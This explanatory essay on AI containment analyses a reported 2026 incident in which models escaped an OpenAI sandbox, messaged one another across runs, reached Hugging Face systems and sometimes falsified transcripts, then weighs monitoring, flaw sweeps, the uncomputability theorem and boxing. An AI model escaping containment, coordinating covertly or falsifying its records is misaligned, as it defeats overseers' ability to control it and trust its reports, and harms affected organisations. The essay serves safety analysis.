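In July 2026, models running at OpenAI got out of a test environment through a service that isolated workloads shared, and separate runs used it to exchange messages. The models then gained access to OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages this way, and that some falsified parts of their transcripts. The falsification is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

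This was recombination because each run was supposed to work alone, with its own task and limited computing power. By leaving messages, the runs could divide work, build on one another's discoveries and continue what others had started. OpenAI concluded that this amplified their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved.

If each of 1,200 runs has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a barrier, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, whether or not the runs can communicate. The expected number that get through is 1.2 if they can't communicate, but if they can, one success may be enough to let all 1,200 through.

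OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July for unrelated reasons, which deleted the agents' messages, but the agents started exchanging messages again within days. A reset doesn't close the route through which agents share information.

OpenAI's account also supports checking that tasks have solutions. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

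An internal team had already noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the response in July didn't understand their significance. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors that read models' reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

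Capabilities can recombine without an unexpected channel or a badly behaved agent. An ordinary summary was enough to cause this among Peters-Gill and colleagues' CaMeL agents. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began when agents generalised from training in which they were supposed to cooperate. Some agents saw the exchange and refused to take part, but a designer can't rely on every agent to refuse.

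A test for recombination has to involve several parts at once. The data-centre company can put a random string in the forecasting program's files and check whether it appears in anything the search program receives. It should then run the whole arrangement, including the engineers who pass on results, and try to produce each harm on its original list. If no part produces a harm when tested alone but the whole arrangement can, the company has found a connection it didn't know about or had underestimated.

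### Whether containment weakens as models improve

OpenAI's incident is the best evidence that it does. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the models got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. A less capable model would probably have got stuck. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced them. Most of the activity came from agents that used very large amounts of reasoning.

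Persistence also increases the risk. Anthropic's seven runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which gave the models plenty of time to look for alternatives when their first approach failed. Stronger models should also be better at working out what a filter removed, but the evidence for this is less clear because most experiments have used models far too small to show how much better.

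Those who doubt the decline point out that many failures had ordinary causes. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that OpenAI's sandboxes shared a component with network access, which security engineers would recognise as bad design. Browser developers, by contrast, have long assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. Anthropic's incidents fit this argument even better, since its models needed no skill to get out.

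Horatau is right about the design, but the same mistake is more dangerous with a stronger model inside, because an open connection does little harm if the model can't use it for anything. OpenAI says in its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and has since traced it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both explanations seem correct, and fixing either problem would have helped.

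Physical disconnection is a stronger reply. A computer with no network hardware can't send a file over the internet, however intelligent the model running on it. But someone still has to bring in tasks and carry out results, and a more capable model can put more persuasive or harmful material into a result of the same length. Disconnection would also require the data-centre company, which rents its language model over the internet, to run a model on its own machines instead.

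Models can also help defenders to find flaws first. Suppose a sandbox has 20 flaws, and a model working inside it has a 10% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%.

If the defenders use a model to find and repair 18 of them beforehand, the chance falls to 19%. This sweep works best with the same model that will later work in the sandbox, because that model will probably miss the same flaws again. A newer model may find the remaining two, so the defenders should repeat the sweep with each new model before giving it any long task. They should also plant some known flaws to check that the model reports what it finds. This would expose a careless model, but a model that deliberately hid a useful flaw might still report the planted ones.

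Anthropic and OpenAI both now use models to test their isolation. Anthropic has models probe its sandboxes for weaknesses, and OpenAI is investing in automated tests against simulated attacks.

Newer models may also need containment less often. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is still very high. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

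On balance, a sandbox that nobody changes will become less reliable as models improve, because its flaws stay the same while the models get better at finding them. Whether a maintained sandbox also becomes less reliable depends on how quickly its owners find flaws compared with the models inside it. The owners have an advantage because they can test the sandbox before the model starts work, but in 2026 both companies made major improvements only after a failure.

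### What the uncomputability theorem proves

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) claims that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, which seems to make all this testing pointless. The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input.

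The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that could always tell whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
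4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem by inspecting the new program. Since nothing can solve it for every program, no such checker exists.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment as requiring a control strategy to stop a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and to let it run otherwise. A sandbox doesn't have to meet the second requirement. It can block every outgoing connection, including harmless ones, without predicting anything about the program inside. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is sceptical of boxing, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

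A designer can choose a program that someone can check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a system meets a requirement is decidable if the system always stops and takes inputs of fixed size, because a checker can in principle try every input. Suppose a scheduling rule reads a job's waiting time, memory use and expected length, each as a 10-bit number. That gives 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, possible inputs. A computer testing a million inputs a second could confirm in 18 minutes that every job that has waited three days gets a high priority.

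Testing every possible input doesn't work for a language model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens can contain around 17,000 bits, and nobody can try 2<sup>17,000</sup> inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default, which requires a reliable judge of what is bad. They also warn that putting a model in a loop, as an agent does, can remove the guarantee that it stops. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps restores that guarantee.

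Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. The theorem doesn't prove this claim about usefulness. As an example of a hard case, they noted that nobody knew which five-state machine in a class of tiny programs writes the most symbols before stopping, a question known as the busy beaver problem. An online group settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

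Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions the definition on different grounds. Two programs can give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory and then erases it, so that anyone watching the memory can read it. Containment therefore depends on how a program computes as well as on its answers, which was also Lampson's point about covert channels. A standard theorem shows that every non-trivial property of a program's answers is undecidable, but it doesn't cover properties of how the program works. Fox therefore considers it an open question whether containment is decidable, though he suspects it isn't. His argument doesn't affect the proof about harm, because that proof uses a narrower definition.

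### Whether developers have already abandoned the box

The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical objection. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "They won't." Fifteen years ago, sceptics assured them that nobody would be foolish enough to let an advanced AI act freely. But developers now connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because this makes money. They argue that if one company held back, a less careful one would take its place.

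This accurately describes most commercial products, but developers have since isolated some of their riskiest work again. OpenAI's pause and stronger sandboxes after the breach are one example. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation, and at the end of August was still holding back some high-risk training environments until people could review them. Both companies accepted delays to do this, which is surprising given Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the incentives.

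The reversal applies only to training, testing and other internal work. The same companies still sell agents that read email and use the internet, and Anthropic's new rules for partners allow internet access in some evaluations. It took break-ins at real organisations to bring about the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a box would fail even if developers used one, because an AI that can't affect the world is useless. If the AI may speak only to one person, Alice, and she builds what it designs without fully understanding it, then it acts on the world through her. This objection is strong when nobody can check the design, but much weaker when people can verify a result without trusting its source, as they can with a computer-checked proof or a scheduling rule that only returns a priority. A sealed search can supply results of that kind, but it can't safely supply a machine whose workings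 nobody understands, and inventions beyond human ability are the main reason anyone would want a superintelligence.
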